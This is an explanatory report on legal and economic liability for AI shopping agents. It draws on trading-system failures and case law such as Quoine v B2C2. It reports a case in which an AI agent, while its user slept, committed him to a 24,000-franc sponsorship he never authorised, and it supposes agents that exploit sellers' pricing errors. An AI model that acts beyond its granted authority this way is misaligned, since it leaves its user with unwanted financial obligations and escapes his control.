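The European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have made fault-based claims under national law easier by giving claimants access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. These rules could have applied to financial losses in countries where people can claim for them. In its work programme of February 2025, the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year. Owners therefore depend on national rules, which differ. For example, someone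 with no contract with the provider can claim purely financial losses more easily in France than in Germany.

### An agent that agreed to a $31,000 sponsorship

*Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) recounts a case from early 2026 that was reported in the New York Times. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and committed Heyneman to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman told the organisers that he couldn't pay, and they threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

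Yao, at Stanford University, would sort such cases by how the person and the agent shared the planning. If the person controls each step, the software is a tool, and ordinary product law applies. If the person sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it, they are planning together. If the agent pursues a goal that nobody gave it, it has drifted, and Yao would hold the developer strictly liable. A court would use the agent's log to decide which of the three categories the harmful step falls into.

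Heyneman's case falls under joint planning. He wanted access to Davos, and the agent chose the sponsorship as a way to get it. Yao compares him to someone who hires an independent contractor, such as a builder who decides how to do the work. The customer is generally not liable for harm that the contractor's methods cause. Yao would therefore hold the developer or the company that deployed the agent responsible if it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or a confirmation step. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority over contracts or payments.

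The same reasoning favours the traveller. Yao's proposed standard of care, the "Reasonable Agent", requires an agent to describe any irreversible or financially significant act and get confirmation before going ahead. Her purchase was irreversible in the way that mattered to her, because the ticket was non-refundable. An approval screen showing only the flight and the price would probably fall short, because it would not have told her this. OpenAI's terms count against her, since they make the user responsible for suitable limits and oversight.

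If a court found the provider 80% at fault and the traveller 20% at fault for not writing a clearer instruction, she would recover $448 and bear $112. Yao does not propose percentages, and the division would depend heavily on the log. The provider normally keeps that log, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a provider whose records are missing or incomplete.

The comparison with a contractor has a weakness, though, because the contractor rule concerns injuries and other torts, while the Davos organisers were asking for money under an agreement. A person can be bound by a contract that an independent broker makes for him, even if he had no control over the broker's methods, as long as the broker had actual or apparent authority. Heyneman's best answer was therefore that he had never authorised a sponsorship or led the organisers to think he had.

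The economic loss rule would then apply to his claim against the provider, because he lost only money. Courts divide fault by percentage mainly in tort cases, so Yao's split assumes that a tort claim is available. A legislature could adopt the Reasonable Agent standard and apply it to financial losses. Without such a law, the framework would work better for the other harms Yao considers, such as self-harm encouraged by a chatbot.

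Yao often groups developers and deployers together, but for purchases they should be treated separately. The agent provider decides whether to have a spending cap and what appears on the approval screen. A developer that only rents out the model controls neither, although it influences how well the model follows instructions. Yao acknowledges that people may get used to confirmation screens and approve without reading, which would leave a record of their consent but give them little protection.

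### When merchants also pay the provider

Claims about conflicts of interest are more promising, because the economic loss rule does not normally block a claim for breach of a duty of loyalty. A human who is legally an agent owes this duty to the person he acts for. He may not take a payment from the other side in connection with the job unless she knows about it and agrees. If he takes one secretly, she can usually claim it from him without proving that the deal was bad. This helps owners, who can rarely show what a better bargainer would have achieved.

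The duty applies only if the provider is the owner's legal agent. An owner could cite OpenAI's marketing as evidence that the company is her agent. PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s ‘Instant Checkout’ Lets Users Shop Via ChatGPT* reports that when OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in 2025, it compared ChatGPT to a personal shopper and said it acts as the user's AI agent. OpenAI could reply that "AI agent" is a technical term and that it promised only to pass information along.

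Merchants paid OpenAI a fee on each Instant Checkout sale. OpenAI said the fee did not influence its product results, but eWeek's *You Can Now Pay for Stuff in ChatGPT* explains that whether a merchant supported Instant Checkout could affect its ranking against others selling the same product. OpenAI refunded the fee if the buyer returned the product, which gave it a reason to avoid unwanted sales. That incentive disappears when the product is a non-refundable ticket.

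Commissions are more dangerous when only some merchants pay them, because the provider then gains more by steering customers to those merchants. Suppose two airlines sell equally good refundable seats, one at $540 and the other at $590. If both pay the provider a 4% commission, it earns $21.60 on the cheaper seat and $23.60 on the more expensive one, so steering a traveller to the more expensive seat earns it an extra $2 and costs her $50. If only the more expensive airline pays a commission, the provider gains $23.60 by steering her there.

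OpenAI takes no cut of Wallet purchases for now, but it has other business with merchants. Its *Terms & policies* lists separate terms for advertisers and for merchants that supply product data. Companies can also set up their own business agents in ChatGPT, so OpenAI could run both the traveller's agent and the airline's. A human agent who acts for both sides of a negotiation needs informed consent from each.

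Regulators have long dealt with human brokers whose customers cannot see who else pays the broker. In the US, stockbrokers must disclose conflicts of interest, may not put their own interests ahead of an ordinary customer's when they recommend a trade, and must look for the best price reasonably available. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the broker Robinhood $65 million. Robinhood charged customers no commission and earned money from the trading firms that it sent their orders to. The SEC found that Robinhood had misled customers about this income, and that worse prices had cost them $34.1 million even after subtracting the commissions they saved. Robinhood settled without admitting or denying the findings.

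A free shopping agent funded by merchants' fees has a similar business model. But the SEC was able to calculate the customers' loss because identical shares have a public price at every moment. The same calculation would be possible for airline seats with matching conditions, but very hard for a used bike.

In 2016 the US Department of Transportation banned airlines and ticket agents from secretly biasing the order in which they display different airlines' flights. Federal law defines a ticket agent to include someone who arranges air travel for others, so the rule might cover a provider whose AI agent books flights. But it would be awkward to apply, because a shopping agent may show its owner only one flight instead of a list.

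### The EU's proposed rule for shopping agents

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would deal with these conflicts directly, but it is not yet binding. The European Parliament and the Council still have to take positions on it, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), and most of its duties would apply only 12 months after it entered into force.

Under Article 26, as Chargeflow describes it, an owner could tell her agent to buy without asking her. If the provider earned a fee for proposing a contract, it would still have to disclose the fee and get her to confirm the contract.

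This requirement would give a provider a commercial reason to refuse such fees, because purchases without them could go through faster. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a fee for proposing a contract. A commission on the traveller's ticket clearly would count, but money from an airline's general advertising budget, paid whether or not she books, might not, although it could influence the agent just as much.

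The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would not make providers pay for honest mistakes. If the traveller had chosen to confirm nothing, no airline had paid a fee, and the agent had misread the fare, the provider would still have complied with Article 26. The Act would not help business buyers, because it covers only dealings between businesses and consumers.

According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements. Breaking one of the new digital fairness duties would also automatically count as an unfair commercial practice. EU law already gives consumers harmed by such practices a right to remedies, including compensation, so an owner whose provider hid a commission could have her own claim.

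Early reactions to the proposal are mixed. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) lists AI agents among the areas where it is still unclear whether the proposal protects consumers well. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026), written for the campaign group European Digital Rights, says the proposal as a whole still leaves too much work to users. That criticism applies to a rule that relies on confirmation, because an owner who has to read and approve each purchase that earns her provider a fee is again the person expected to notice the word "non-refundable".

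## How markets handled losses from trading programs

Financial exchanges have decades of experience with programs that make binding deals with other programs. Software faults and typing errors have cost trading firms hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes, and exchanges, regulators and courts then had to decide whether the deals would stand. They mostly base that decision on how far the price was from the market price. This test helps with some agent purchases, but not with a ticket that has an ordinary price and the wrong refund conditions.

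### The Flash Crash

US share prices were already falling on 6 May 2010, partly because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell $4.1 billion of E-mini futures, contracts that track the S&P 500 share index, according to Kiplinger's *Lessons from the May 6 Flash Crash*. Other firms' programs reacted to the sales, and some professional traders stopped buying.

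Schapiro (2010), the SEC's chair, gave Congress a chronology of the market disruption five days after it happened, in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. The Dow Jones average fell 573 points in five minutes, then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Some shares fell much further. One opened above $40, traded at a penny, and closed above $40 again.

The penny trades happened when the serious offers to buy ran out and market orders to sell went through at stub quotes. A market order is an instruction to buy or sell at the best price available, whatever that is. A stub quote is a placeholder, such as an offer to buy at a penny, from a dealer who has to post some price but expects nobody to accept it. Schapiro thought a person would probably have stopped these trades.

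After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at a price at least 60% away from the last price before 2:40. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, but let many more trades at badly depressed prices stand.

Suppose a share stood at $40 at 2:40, which made the cut-off for cancelling trades $16. An investor who sold 100 shares at $15 got them back, while one who sold 100 at $17 had given up $2,300 compared with the earlier price. Cancelling could also hurt buyers. If someone bought a share at $15 and resold it at $30, the exchanges cancelled only the purchase, so he had to buy another share to deliver. If the price was back at $40, he lost $10 instead of making $15.

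The exchanges picked the 60% figure after the event and did not explain it. In the Federal Register notice *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc*, the SEC noted reports that this had added to investors' confusion. According to a 2012 Federal Register notice, the SEC approved rules in September 2010 to set clearer standards and reduce the exchanges' discretion. The new cut-offs ranged from 3% to 10% for a single stock, depending on its price, and rose to 30% for events affecting 20 or more stocks. The SEC also banned stub quotes.

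### Knight Capital

The new rules faced a major test on 1 August 2012. Knight Capital was a broker whose trading made up about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its error back nine years:

1. Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the code that made Power Peg stop once an order was complete, and nobody tested the function again.
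2. In late July 2012, Knight installed new software that reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
3. When the market opened on 1 August, customers' orders reached the eighth server and turned on Power Peg, which kept sending out orders for trades that were already complete.
4. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the other seven servers. That turned on Power Peg there too.

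In about 45 minutes, a fault in Knight Capital's trading program turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account whose $2 million limit was not connected to anything that could block an order.

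The loss almost bankrupted Knight, according to Treasury & Risk's *Nasdaq Cancels Some Trades* (2012). Knight's parent company merged with a competitor, Getco, the following year. Knight also agreed to pay a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013). Its customers did not pay for the surplus trades, because those were in Knight's own account. Other traders got better or worse prices than they otherwise would have, depending on whether they were buying or selling.

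### Why most of Knight's trades stood

The New York Stock Exchange found irregular trading in 140 stocks that morning but cancelled trades in only six, according to City A.M.'s *Technical glitch forces NYSE to cancel trades*. One of the six was Wizzard Software, which reached $14.76 after closing at $3.50 the day before.

Most of Knight's trades stood because of the price rule. The error affected well over 20 stocks, so trades could be cancelled only where the price had moved by at least 30%, and most prices had moved much less. The SEC counted only 37 stocks in which the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half of the trading. It did not matter that the trades were plainly a mistake, or that the mistake was Knight's own. Nasdaq's version of the rule, as Treasury & Risk quotes it, also tests the price, covering trades "substantially inconsistent with the market price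 at the time of execution".

A trader who sold Knight a $10 share for $10.30 had no way to tell that anything was wrong, and might already have spent the money on other shares. If a firm could cancel such trades by proving that its software was faulty, nobody could rely on a sale until the firm had finished investigating. The firm would also ask to cancel only the trades that had lost it money. Someone who buys a $40 share for a penny has much less reason to expect the trade to stand.

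Schapiro said in a statement quoted in CMS's *SEC* (2012) that the clear rules had given the market certainty about which trades could be cancelled. The rules also left almost the whole loss with the company that caused it.

### *Quoine v. B2C2*: whose mistake counts?

When no published rule covers a bad trade, a court has to apply the law of mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal applied it to a deal between two programs in *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), which the judges believed was the first such case.

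Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was its main market maker, a trader that constantly offers to buy and sell so that others can trade. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that collected prices from other exchanges. The program stopped placing new orders to trade the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin. Someone had switched off the error notifications, so nobody noticed as the existing orders ran out over the next six days.

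B2C2 traded on the exchange with its own program, which normally set prices from the 20 best orders available. Maxime Boonen, the director who designed it, had added a default price in case there were too few orders. In that case, the program would offer to sell ether for 10 bitcoin each, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.

On the night of 19 April, the shortage of orders caused Quoine's platform to calculate that two customers could no longer repay ether they had borrowed. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which soon became B2C2's default price. In 13 trades, the customers' accounts paid 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have cost about 12 bitcoin. The platform did not check whether the customers had enough bitcoin to pay, and one owned only about 13.5.

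Boonen emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning with the message "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day, and B2C2 sued.

Under Quoine's terms, a filled order was "irreversible". But Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website, which said that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The court held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that their terms had changed. The statement would not have helped Quoine anyway, since both programs had produced the orders they were designed to produce.

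Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew of the mistake. If the other side should have known but didn't, a court can set the contract aside only if that side also behaved unconscionably.

No human at either company knew about the trades when they happened, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. The judges decided, four to one, that it was the knowledge of the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he set the default price, he knew or should have known that only someone making a mistake would accept it, and whether he was trying to profit from such mistakes. Anything he learned between writing the program and the trades would also count.

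The trial judge had found that Boonen added the default price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 in unexpected conditions. Boonen had lowered it twice, from a very high number to 50 bitcoin and then to 10. He did not expect anyone to pay it, but he had not meant it to trap customers. The majority therefore upheld the trades. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the platform would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances of the deal and not about a term of the contract.

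Quoine was therefore liable to B2C2 for breach of contract, with damages to be decided at a later hearing. As with Knight, the company whose technical error started the problem was liable, although Quoine, unlike Knight, had not been a party to the trades.

Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let Quoine reverse the trades, writing that computers are "outworkers, not overlords." He asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades and the state of the market, and found the answer easy because Boonen himself had seen at once that something had broken. Nobody had shown that reversal would harm B2C2 or any outsider, so Mance thought it unconscionable for B2C2 to keep the windfall.

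The majority called this kind of inquiry artificial, because the parties had chosen to let programs trade for them and had not bargained for a right to review the results. The majority's approach makes contracts more certain, but the more extreme and unforeseen an accident is, the harder it is to show that a programmer had it in mind. Mance's test deals better with a price 250 times too high, but it would be harder to apply to a price 50% too high, where reasonable traders might disagree.

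### The programmer test and AI models

The majority could examine Boonen's intentions because he had chosen the number 10 himself and B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same input always gave the same output. An AI model can respond differently to the same offer, and nobody writes down in advance what price it will accept. The trial judge expected the law to develop for this reason, especially for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

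Suppose the airline's agent offers a $560 seat for $56 and the traveller's agent takes it. To cancel the sale under the majority's test, the airline must show that someone on the traveller's side knew, or should have known, that the price was a mistake. The model developer's engineers probably never thought about air fares, and the traveller only asked for a cheap flight. The agent provider is the most likely to meet the test, because it writes the agent's standing instructions.

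If the agent's instructions are to look for pricing errors and book before the seller notices, the airline has a strong case. If they are only to find the lowest price, there may be no human with the required knowledge, even if the agent learned in training to exploit errors. The airline would then have to honour the fare unless some other rule released it.

The majority narrows this gap by counting what the person running the program learns before the contract. If the provider sees from its logs that its agents keep buying at obviously wrong prices, and leaves them running to benefit from it, a court could treat that as knowledge. Deliberately refusing to look at the logs would not protect the provider either, because the court counts shutting one's eyes to the obvious as actual knowledge.

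The agent's written reasoning might also include a line such as "this fare is probably an error". It is unclear whether that line counts under the majority's test if no human read it before the purchase. Mance's test avoids the problem because it depends on what a reasonable buyer would think of a $56 fare. It is also close to the rule on unexpected actions in the UN's Model Law on Automated Contracting. Mance's test seems better suited to AI models, and the majority's reasoning does not rule it out for them, because the majority tied their own test to deterministic programs.

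The traveller would still be bound by her purchase of the $560 non-refundable ticket under either test. A reasonable person at the airline would have seen an ordinary sale at an ordinary price. Her belief that her agent would follow her instructions also resembles the Quoine customers' belief that the platform would work. The majority did not accept that the customers' belief was a mistake about the contract.

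### Limits that the broker must control

Regulators also try to stop bad orders before they reach the market. The SEC adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash. A broker with a direct connection to an exchange must have automatic checks that block:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit
- orders with an abnormal price or size
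- orders that look like duplicates

The rule applies even when customers run their own trading programs through the broker's connection. The broker must keep direct control of the limits so that customers cannot switch them off. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

Knight had been breaking this rule for more than a year before its accident. It checked orders as they entered its systems but had too few checks at the last point before the exchange, where Power Peg was producing the extra orders. Comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones could have exposed the fault.

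Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the faulty system. One lesson in WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* is that brokers need controls to halt a system that behaves abnormally. Traders call such a control a kill switch, and EU rules have required trading firms to have one since 2018.

In 2013, US exchanges also introduced price bands that block trades too far from a share's recent average price. These bands reduce the need to cancel trades but do not prevent every disorderly fall. On 24 August 2015, 19% of exchange-traded funds, which trade like shares, fell by 20% or more, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. One adviser's clients lost $5.5 million within three minutes of the market opening.

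### What the controls missed at Citigroup

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of this. The other $189 billion went to a trading algorithm designed to sell it in portions over the rest of the day. The algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, 24 times the amount the trader intended, before the trader cancelled the order.

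A Citigroup trader entered the amount of an order in a field meant for the number of units, and Sweden's main share index fell by about 8% within minutes. Caproasia's *UK Regulators Fine Citigroup $79 Million for European Fat-Finger Equity Trade Error* (2024) repeats an early press estimate that the error cost Citigroup more than $50 million. It also repeats the early explanation that the trader had typed an extra zero, but that would have produced an order for only $580 million.

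The bank had checks on order size, but none that rejected the whole order. The trader saw a pop-up with a long list of warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling through them.

The FCA fined Citigroup £27.8 million, and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it another £33.9 million (*Final Notice*, 2024). The fines were for failures in the bank's controls over several years, not just for one typing error. An agent provider that lets owners skip a warning faces no comparable fine.

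Better limits would have stopped the $444 billion order, but not an order from the same trader to sell $58 million of the wrong shares, because its size and prices would have been normal.

### What carries over to agent purchases

The flight example shows how far each control would help:

| Control in financial markets | Equivalent for agent purchases | Effect on the $560 ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling trades far from the market price | Cancelling sales at obviously wrong prices | None, because $560 is a normal fare |
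| Limits on the size of orders | A spending cap that the wallet or card bank enforces | None, because the cap is $600 |
| Blocking duplicate orders | Blocking a second ticket for the same trip | None, because she bought one ticket |
| A kill switch | The provider suspends purchases after a faulty update | Could protect later travellers, but not her |

A published cut-off for wrong prices would still help shops and buyers. A card network or large marketplace could let either side cancel within a day if the price was, say, 60% away from the seller's usual price. That would settle the case of the $56 seat without anyone examining a programmer's intentions. It would work for goods with a stable list price, less well for air fares that change by the hour, and hardly at all for a used bike.

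Exchanges can also undo a trade more easily than a shop can undo a sale. They hold a record of both sides, the shares are interchangeable, and they usually act the same day. When an agent buys something, no central venue records both the owner's instruction and the seller's offer. The traveller discovers her problem weeks later, when the airline may no longer be able to resell the seat.

The most useful lesson from Knight is that some errors are visible only when orders are viewed together. Many of its millions of orders would have looked normal to the exchange, and only Knight could see that together they made no sense. Similarly, if an update caused an agent to ignore the word "refundable", 10,000 owners might receive the wrong ticket. Each payment would be within its owner's limit, so the banks' checks would find nothing. The agent provider could notice that non-refundable purchases had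 doubled overnight and stop its agents from buying. The market access rule makes brokers responsible for such controls. A similar duty for agent providers would not require standard goods or visible market prices, but providers would need records of what owners had asked for.

It is harder to justify making owners bear losses as trading firms do. Knight and Citigroup ran the systems that failed, could test them, and had enough money to survive the loss, Knight only barely. B2C2 had written its own program. The traveller did not write, run or test the software that buys for her, so she is more like one of Knight's customers than like Knight. But those customers got the shares they had ordered, and the surplus stayed with Knight because the trades were in its account, whereas her agent's mistake is charged to her own card.

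An agent provider that bought tickets in its own name and resold them to owners would be closer to Knight's position. If its agent bought a non-refundable ticket for an owner who had ordered a refundable one, the provider would be left with the ticket unless its terms required the owner to take it.

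## How liability rules change the incentive to build safe agents

A provider that had to bear the cost of the unwanted $560 ticket would have a reason to spend money on preventing such purchases. Economists who study accident law ask how much it should spend, and whether somebody else could prevent the mistake for less. They developed their theory for trampled crops, factories and car accidents, but the same calculations apply to AI agents.

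### Expected losses and the cost of care

The expected loss from a purchase is the chance of an error multiplied by what the error costs. Someone can usually lower that chance by spending money or effort, which economists call care. Shavell (2008), in *liability for accidents*, describes the aim as minimising

total cost = *x* + *p*(*x*) × *h*

where *x* is the spending on care, *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and *h* is the harm. Another dollar of care is worth spending only if it lowers the expected loss by more than a dollar, so the best number of errors is rarely zero.

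The economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960 that either side can often prevent a harm. If a rancher's cattle trample a farmer's corn, the rancher can build a fence or the farmer can plant elsewhere. Suppose a $50 fence would save $100 of corn. If the rancher is liable, he builds the fence. If he isn't, the farmer can pay him to build it. If bargaining costs nothing, the fence gets built either way, and the law affects only who pays for it. But bargaining takes time and money, and a traveller can't negotiate with a model developer over one plane ticket.

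In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that when such bargains are too expensive, the loss should fall on the party that could have prevented it most cheaply, now called the least-cost avoider. That party need not have done anything wrong. The Federalist Society's *best cost avoider* gives the example of a household near a polluting factory. If moving is the cheapest solution, the household is the least-cost avoider, though many people would find that unfair.

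Shavell, a Harvard economist, compares two liability rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes a loss pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than a court requires. Both rules can produce the right amount of care. A strictly liable company bears the total cost of care and accidents, so it looks for the combination that costs least. Under a negligence rule, the company takes the required care to avoid paying for losses.

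A court has more to decide under a negligence rule, because it must work out how much care was worthwhile and how much the company took. Some kinds of care are very hard to judge this way, such as research and development, which Shavell mentions. A court can find out whether a provider tested an update before releasing it, but it could hardly decide whether the provider should have spent another $10 million on teaching its model to follow instructions. Of the two rules, only strict liability gives the provider a reason to spend that money.

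### An error that costs $300

As an invented example, suppose an agent makes an error in 4% of purchases and each error costs $300. The provider can cut the rate to 1% by spending $3 per purchase, perhaps on a second model that compares each order with the owner's request. The owner can also cut it to 1% by checking every order herself, which takes $10 of her time per order.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Expected loss | Total per purchase |
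|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 4% × $300 = $12 | $12 |
| The provider | $3 | 1% × $300 = $3 | $6 |
| The owner | $10 | 1% × $300 = $3 | $13 |
| Both, if each catches three-quarters of errors independently | $13 | 0.25% × $300 = $0.75 | $13.75 |

The provider is the least-cost avoider. Whether it actually spends the $3 depends on who pays for errors and on what buyers know.

If owners can see how often each agent errs, providers have the same incentive to take care whether the owner or the provider pays for errors. An owner who pays expects to lose $12 a purchase with a careless agent. A careful agent costs her $3 in losses and $3 in higher fees, so she chooses it, and careless providers lose their customers. If the provider pays instead, it takes care because that cuts its costs from $12 to $6, and competition leads it to charge her $6.

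Merchant liability gives a worse result. When the merchant refunds every error, an owner loses nothing by using a careless agent and saves $3 in fees. If the merchant recovers its losses by adding $12 to every agent order, the owner still prefers the careless agent, and the total cost stays at $12.

The merchant could charge owners of careless agents $12 extra and owners of careful ones only $3. It could also pay providers to take care, since each $3 it paid would save it $9. A marketplace as large as Amazon might be able to do either, but a small shop that gets a few orders a week from each of thirty agents could not.

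Now suppose buyers cannot tell a careful agent from a careless one. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, uses restaurants as an example. If restaurants don't pay for food poisoning and diners know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene cannot charge more for its meals. Similarly, a provider that takes care would have to charge $3 extra for a difference buyers can't see, so it stops taking care and owners bear losses of $12 a purchase. Owners don't check the orders themselves because checking costs $10 and saves only $9.

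If the provider has to pay, buyers' ignorance makes no difference, because the provider still saves money by taking care.

| Who pays for errors | Total if buyers can see quality | Total if they cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | $6 | $12 |
| Merchant, charging every agent's owner the same | $12 | $12 |
| Provider | $6 | $6 |

A negligence rule that required the provider to spend $3 on care would also bring the total cost to $6, and the owner would bear the remaining $3 of losses. Shavell shows that this works well as long as customers know the average risk. If they underestimate it, they buy too much.

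Real owners probably can't tell much about an agent's quality. The employees in Anthropic's market rated deals made by its stronger and weaker models almost equally, and a provider can switch models overnight.

The least-cost avoider can also change with the cost of an error. The provider's extra check costs $3 a purchase and prevents three errors in every hundred purchases, so it is worthwhile only when an error costs more than $100. On a $30 pair of headphones, a fully liable provider should skip the check and pay for the errors.

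If checking cost the owner $2 instead of $10, the total with owner care would be $5, and she would become the least-cost avoider. The provider strongly influences the cost of checking, because it decides whether the approval screen shows the refund conditions or only links to them.

### When the owner is careless too

The example so far assumes that every owner gives a clear instruction. Suppose instead that writing a clear instruction takes 50 cents' worth of the owner's time, and that a vague instruction raises the error rate by three percentage points, which adds $9 in expected losses. The results below are for buyers who cannot see an agent's quality.

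| Who pays for errors | What each side does | Total per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Provider, always | The provider takes care; the owner is vague | $3 + 4% × $300 = $15 |
| Owner | The provider is careless; the owner is clear | $0.50 + 4% × $300 = $12.50 |
| Provider, unless the instruction was vague | Both take care | $0.50 + $3 + 1% × $300 = $6.50 |

Full provider liability does worst here, because an owner who always gets her money back has no reason to spend 50 cents on a clear instruction. Careful owners also subsidise careless ones. If half of all owners give vague instructions, the provider's average cost is $10.50 a purchase, and a careful owner charged that average pays $4.50 more per purchase than she costs the provider.

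The exception for vague instructions is a form of contributory negligence, a defence based on the victim's own carelessness. Shavell notes that strict liability with this defence leads both sides to take the right amount of care, and so does an ordinary negligence rule, provided courts set the standards correctly.

Setting the owner's standard of care too high would undo the benefit. If a court also treated her failure to make the $10 check as careless, she would make the check to avoid bearing the whole loss. The provider would then stop spending $3 on its own care, because that care would save it only $2.25. The total cost would rise to $13.50, including her 50 cents. The instruction in OpenAI's terms that users review what their agents do comes close to this higher standard.

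Full liability also affects how often people use their agents. In Shavell's example, someone who is compensated for every power mower accident has no reason to mow the lawn less often. Similarly, the owner of an agent with a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for each purchase, even though each one costs $6 in care and expected losses. She may therefore delegate a purchase that saves her only $2 of effort. A fee per purchase would solve this.

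Among strangers, such as drivers and pedestrians, no liability rule can make both sides choose the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the whole loss and they can't both do so.

### The chip-card liability shift

Card networks used liability to change behaviour in the United States on 1 October 2015. Older cards stored their details on a magnetic stripe, which criminals could copy onto a blank card. A chip produces a new code for every purchase, so a copied code is useless. But chips help only if the issuing bank puts one on the card and the shop has a terminal that reads it. Before October 2015, issuing banks bore most of the loss from counterfeit cards used in shops, so a shop that bought new terminals would mainly have saved those banks money.

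The networks changed who paid for a counterfeit card used in a shop:

| | Shop could read chips | Shop could not |
|---|---|---|
| The real card had a chip | Issuer | Merchant |
| The real card had only a stripe | Issuer | Issuer |

An issuer could pass on the loss only after paying for chip cards, and a merchant could avoid the loss by installing a terminal. Wagman cites this as a powerful incentive to upgrade.

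Visa counted about 392,000 US merchant locations that accepted chip cards in September 2015 and about 3.7 million, or roughly 80% of storefronts, in 2019. It reported that counterfeit fraud at merchants that had upgraded had fallen by more than three-quarters by the end of 2018.

Fraud also moved online, where no terminal reads the chip. The Federal Reserve found that total card fraud increased from 2015 to 2016. In-person fraud fell from about $3.7 billion to $2.9 billion, but remote fraud rose from $3.4 billion to $4.6 billion.

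The liability shift doesn't explain all of these changes. Online shopping was growing anyway, and large data breaches had already pushed banks towards chip cards. Visa's figure covers only merchants that upgraded, so it leaves out any fraud that moved to those that hadn't.

Some merchants could not comply in time because they needed certified software as well as a terminal. Many had bought terminals but were still waiting for certification when the rule took effect. Small grocers sued the networks over this in 2016. The same year, Visa stopped issuers from passing on counterfeit charges under $25 to merchants. Petrol stations, which had to replace expensive pumps, eventually got until April 2021 to comply.

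A similar shift for agents could make a provider pay if it failed to record the owner's conditions, or a merchant pay if it failed to check them. A bank could verify either failure at little cost, just as it can verify whether a merchant had a chip terminal. But a chip stops nearly all copying, and no available safeguard prevents misunderstandings as reliably. A provider could record every condition it recognised and still miss the one the traveller cared about. Losses might then move to purchases whose conditions don't fit a standard field, much as fraud moved online.

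### The case for leaving losses with owners

The owner knows best what she wants. She writes the instruction, chooses the agent and sets the spending cap, and she can make risky purchases herself. If she bears the loss, nobody has to investigate her complaint or work out whether she is lying.

Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive. If settling a $300 claim costs another $300, and 1% of purchases still go wrong when the provider takes care, disputes add an average of $3 to every purchase. Provider liability then costs $9 per purchase instead of $6, which is still less than the $12 that careless agents cost when owners bear the losses. But if owners could see an agent's quality, making them bear the losses would be the cheapest rule, because it would produce careful agents without the disputes.

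Owners mostly cannot see how risky each provider's agent is. Providers can argue that owners accept the risk when they accept the terms of service. Shavell considers this defence for customers who know the average risk but not the risk from each seller. These customers accept the risk knowingly, but sellers still take too little care, so on his assumptions courts should reject the defence. In the example, each owner would knowingly accept an expected loss of $12 that her provider could have cut to $3 by spending $3.

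### Merchant liability and the right to block agents

Merchants' one real advantage is that they can often reduce a loss after it happens. A shop can resell a returned blazer, and an airline can resell a cancelled seat. Merchants also already have refund systems. A rule that makes them pay for losses gives them a reason to write clear product descriptions, send prompt confirmations and offer generous cancellation periods.

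But a merchant can't make someone else's agent read more carefully, so it may refuse agents altogether. If it earns $5 on an order before the cost of errors, it loses $7 on each order from a careless agent and makes $2 on each from a careful one. A merchant that can't tell them apart may block both, and careful owners then lose the use of their agents.

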